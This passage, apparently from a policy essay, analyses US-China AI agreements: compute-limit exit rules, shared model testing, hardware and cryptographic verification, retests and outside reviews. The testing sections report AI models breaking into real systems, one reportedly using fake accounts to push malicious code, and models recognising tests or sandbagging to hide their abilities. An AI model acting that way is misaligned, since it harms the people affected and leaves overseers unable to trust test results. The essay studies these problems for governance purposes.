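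Another essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, because both powers can then reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. But Gan's near-equal rivals have less time to respond to a breakout, so a close race may make an agreement both more attractive and harder to keep. Close rivals would therefore need better monitoring than Gan's leader and follower, starting on the first day.

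*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper the think tank R Street wrote a week before one of the Trump-Xi summits, recommends talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warns against signing anything binding. It relies on two cases. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. According to R Street, AI is as hard to check as biological weapons because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

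That last claim is too strong, since the argument for it is about counting a model's parameters, while a compute limit counts chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. R Street's case is stronger if it means that tonnage was a steadier measure of fighting power than FLOP is of ability. The biological weapons convention had no inspectors, so it is a warning against unverified treaties but weaker evidence about verified ones. For now, both governments are doing roughly what R Street advises.

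### How would a limit end?

The naval treaty raises the question of how an agreement would end, which negotiators would have to settle before anyone signs. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after researchers had built a record over years of solving AI safety problems. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They expect this could take decades, whereas Gan's example runs out in 19 months. The two timelines are compatible only if monitoring becomes much cheaper or the parties also stop their stocks of chips from growing.

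None of the earlier treaties Finke examines, including the main nuclear, biological and environmental ones, names conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mainly set out how a single state may leave. Finke compares several options by how well they track the real danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily parties can verify them, and whether they have worked before.

| Exit rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
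|---|---|---|
| None, so ending needs everyone's consent | Easy to verify | The limit may outlast the danger |
| Fixed end date | Easy to verify, with good precedents | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Governments keep a way out | Parties may dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
| Approval by a council of experts | Follows the actual risk | Governments may disagree with the experts |

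Finke recommends combining them. The limit would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation founded at the start would then specify the conditions for safe development. In the meantime, a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to reach the limit. He notes that faster construction would change the calculation. The notice period is shorter than in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

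Gan's numbers are a reason to make open withdrawal easy. A follower that starts racing in secret at month 24 catches up in less than six months, and the leader doesn't know about it for part of that time. Four months' notice lets the leader start responding earlier, so a state with a real grievance does less damage by leaving than by cheating.

A fixed end date encourages the kind of last-round defection seen in Intelligence Rising and among the language models playing games with a known end. Under Finke's plan, the end of the period brings new conditions instead of unrestricted competition, which should weaken the incentive to prepare for a race. The plan works only if governments believe that the new organisation will still have some power after the period ends.

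## Which findings carry over to shared testing of AI models?

Governments that only compare their methods for testing AI models have little reason to cheat one another. If an agreement requires them to hold back a model after a bad test result, they face most of the problems seen in the climate and disarmament games. They also face the new problem that nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

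### What would states agree to?

A full evaluation agreement would contain common tests, a threshold that triggers action, an exchange of results, and access to models for outside testers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with all four. It would have to include the United States and China, and would cover civilian and military models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would set the amount. Earlier proposals put such thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

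A developer could legally cross the threshold, but it would have to let public testers examine the model during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make it pause. Scholefield and colleagues therefore call their treaty conditional.

Testers with black-box access use a model as a customer would, while those with white-box access can study its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and even retrain it. The treaty requires public testers to have white-box access or something between the two. Governments might grant that only to their own institutes, so members would have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's results on American models.

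Proposals for talks between the United States and China are far more modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest that experts from both governments compare how they test for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, without either side promising anything in return. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models, and postpone discussion of red lines. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also wants to begin with testing, including how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. The Center for American Progress cites a bolder Chinese idea, "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could do serious harm.

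| Part of the agreement | Conditional treaty | Modest US-China proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Public institutes run them during development | Experts compare methods |
| Threshold for action | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | None at first |
| Exchange of results | Institutes accept one another's results | Each side shares what it chooses |
| Outside access to models | Public testers see inside the model | None |

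The United States and China already have approaches to testing that they could compare. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a US executive order in June told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release. The Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the Shanghai lab's results similar to his own company's.

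### Why comparing tests is easier than acting on them

Suppose each of two states can share its testing methods or keep them to itself. A state that shares loses 1 point in staff time and secrecy, and the other state gains 3 points from better tests. The state that shares also gains 2 points because its rival's models become safer, and a disaster caused by those models could hurt both states.

| Comparing methods | B shares | B keeps its methods |
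|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A keeps its methods** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

State A does better by sharing, whatever state B does (4 rather than 3, and 1 rather than 0). Neither state needs a promise from the other, so neither has to verify compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander's "parallel" approach, in which each side acts for its own reasons, fits this game well. The Center for American Progress makes a similar case for publishing research on how to control AI models even if China doesn't reciprocate.

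The result depends on what the states share. If a method also reveals how to draw dangerous knowledge out of a model, sharing it might lower a state's payoff by 3 instead of 1. The states would then face a prisoner's dilemma. A state that shared alone would lose 1, one that kept its methods while the other shared would still get 3, and if both shared, each would get only 2. Singer's limits on the exchange avoid this dilemma. Neither side should explain the prompts it uses to make models disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised biological knowledge it feeds into them.

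Now suppose each of the two states has a model that has failed a common test. Releasing the model anyway gives that state a commercial and military advantage worth 5, but causes an expected damage of 3 to each state.

| Acting on a bad result | B holds its model back | B releases it |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its model back** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A releases it** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

This is also a prisoner's dilemma, because releasing its model leaves a state better off by 2 whatever the other does. If the expected damage to each state were above 5, a state would hold its own model back without any treaty. If it were below 2.5, both would gain from releasing. An agreement to act on test results therefore matters when the damage is between 2.5 and 5, where both would lose if both released but neither would hold back alone. Two governments that interpret the same test differently may disagree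 about whether they are in that range.

The five features of a simulation that affect whether its findings carry over also look very different for the two activities.

| Feature | Comparing methods | Acting on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Two are enough | Every state with a capable developer |
| Private gain from defecting | Little or none | A commercial or military lead |
| Visibility of cheating | Hardly matters | Good for released models, poor for models used in secret |
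| Speed at which stakes change | Months, so tests go out of date | Months |
| Can losses be undone? | No, but they are small | Not once anyone can download the model |

The findings on free riders and broken promises therefore have little bearing on talks about methods, but they plausibly carry over to any duty to hold a model back. The last row matters most for China, whose developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download. In the European cabinet exercises, governments lost their leverage over one developer because a second developer's model could be downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander have good diplomatic reasons to leave open-source policy out of the talks, but a duty to hold models back could work only if it covered open-source models too.

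If test results decided what a government had to do, governments would also bargain over the tests. A government that expected its own models to fail would have reason to propose easier tests. The rule that did best in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, one common commitment set by the lowest proposal, would then produce a common test that detects very little.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

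A state that accepts another state's test results needs to know that the testers examined the right model and reported what they found. Scher and Thiergart regard this as nearly solved in theory, at least for simple tests. The method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data inside from both.

During the test, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code that changes if anybody alters either. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key. When the model is in use, the chip does the same, and an inspector compares the two fingerprints without seeing the weights. The developer doesn't see the test questions, which can be as sensitive as the model if they are about making weapons.

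Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that this would take one to four years to develop. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand a serious physical attack. A government testing its own country's models could mount such an attack because it would control the building.

A newer method relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic researchers and outside cryptographers describe FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. They suggest that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The drawback is the overhead, which is 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*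 (2026).

Inspectors would not need a proof for every answer, though. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of its responses, inspectors who demanded proofs for 300 randomly chosen responses would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). For a service that answers millions of questions, 300 proofs would add very little expense.

Even with matching fingerprints or valid proofs, changes made after testing would remain a problem. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A secure log of every change could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one, but negotiators would have to decide how much change requires a new test.

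Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute did this when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That result is useful, but customers use the model with its safeguards on. An agreement would have to specify whether a result applies to the weights alone or to the complete product, including its safeguards.

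### Announced retests

States could begin with a cheaper check. Once a model is on sale, foreign testers can use it as customers, ask it the same questions, and see whether its performance roughly matches the official results. Kilgour and Brams' finding on announced inspection should carry over well. An agency could announce how many released models it will retest and what it will do if the results don't match, while keeping the dates and questions secret. If it published the questions, developers could train their models to answer them.

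Retests are also much cheaper than visits to a military base, so inspectors can make up for a weak test by repeating it. If one retest has a 10% chance of detecting a substituted model, three independent retests have a 27% chance of detecting it at least once.

The approach fails for models that nobody outside can use. Scher and Thiergart expect economic and military uses of a powerful model to be fairly easy to notice, but not its use in AI research or cyber operations. A secret lead would also be worth most in those last two uses. Testers would need to find out which of these hidden models exist, which would require the same chip tracking and site visits as a compute limit.

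Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. A rival can infer from a high hacking score alone how strong the other side's cyber forces may become. A state that receives detailed results may also learn how to attack the model. Black-box retests reveal little more than any customer could discover, so governments are most likely to accept them first.

### What does a bad result prove?

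Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If a government had promised to hold back every flagged model, about 70% of the models it held back would be harmless. O'Neill's argument that a better test can leave more doubt after an alarm probably also carries over, since developers who expect a good test will submit fewer dangerous models.

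An agreement could deal with this by requiring a short delay and a deeper test after a first flag. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 77% of the models that fail both are dangerous. But only 32 of the 50 dangerous models fail both.

These figures assume that the test works, and Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that dangerous-capability tests are more convincing when a model fails them than when it passes. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them won't necessarily be able to help a novice do so. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's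 help.

Even the reassuring result is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Models or their developers may also deliberately hide what the models can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging halved the test's detection rate to 40% in the example, the share of dangerous models among those that passed would rise from 1.2% to 3.4%. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown its full ability.

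Testers who trust each other can still disagree about how to explain their results. Anthropic and the British institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared in the hacking scenario. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. American and Chinese testers would have less reason to trust each other's explanations.

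### A reviewer with limited evidence

An outside review of Anthropic shows how this works even when the company cooperates. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It listed as a limitation that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

METR, an American research group that evaluates frontier models, then assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

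Jurkovic and colleagues took on the work before Anthropic published an update on how it deals with independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access to information that the update described. They expected later reviews to have different terms. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they have little way to tell whether it leaves out unfavourable evidence.

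Under a treaty in which states accept one another's test results, a foreign government might learn only that a reviewer had approved a model. It would also need to know what evidence the reviewer saw. If a state can use a veto to suppress reviews it dislikes, a favourable review is weaker evidence, because other governments can't tell how many unfavourable ones the state has suppressed.

METR had much better access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered the risks from AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is awkward for any treaty built on thresholds, since even a reviewer this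 well informed could not say for certain whether a company had crossed one.

The terms of the November review would suit an agreement between states. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Under the same terms, a government could keep information secret but could not hide that it was important to the findings.

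Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed, which led them to a fourth case.

Barrett and Dannenberg's students raised their targets and pledges when others would review them, but review had no reliable effect on how much they gave. This plausibly carries over to testing. METR's reviews have affected what a company discloses. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. But none of the reviews described here shows whether outside scrutiny makes a developer hold back a profitable model. The developers also invited the scrutiny,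 and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), are all American companies, so a government reviewing a rival's models could expect less help.

### Should testing come first?

In support of starting with tests, GCSP argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical steps. The examples are real but selective, because they leave out narrow steps that led nowhere, such as the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Singer recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

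The simulations also offer some support for shared testing. In Intelligence Rising, the groups with the best chances had built trust over several game years before they signed treaties. Shared tests could also reduce uncertainty about where danger begins. But in the threshold games, only very precise information restored cooperation, and today's tests are far less precise than that.

Tests may not become reliable in time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying safety commitments before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder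 to measure. This is a good reason to begin joint work on tests now, and an equally good reason not to delay a binding limit until the tests are reliable.

Critics fear that testing talks will cause such a wait. The Center for American Progress argues that, given the pace of AI development, asking American and Chinese companies to police themselves and share information is not enough. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Governments that think this way could use an exchange of testing methods to look active while avoiding harder commitments. If Gan's reasoning about chips is right, delaying a compute limit would also mean starting it with a larger stock of chips, which would give each side less time to respond to a breakout.

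Dannenberg and colleagues found that a less demanding treaty attracted no more members than a strict one, which should worry anyone who hopes that modest terms will bring states in. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that peer review, a weak measure, did harm. Neither experiment had groups start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later, as supporters of testing propose, so the results don't settle whether that approach would work.

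The objection has limited force for now, because neither government has offered a compute limit that talks on testing could displace. It would become serious if one government offered a limit and the other responded by proposing another round of expert meetings. Governments could guard against this by keeping any talks on limits separate from talks on testing, so that neither depends on progress in the other, and by setting a date for deciding which test results require action.

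The two governments could try the first such rule on a single danger that both already test for in similar ways. Each would promise to delay any of its models that failed, and would retest the models the other released. The likely damage would have to fall in the range where each government is tempted to release a failing model anyway. Otherwise the trial could not show whether either keeps its promise.
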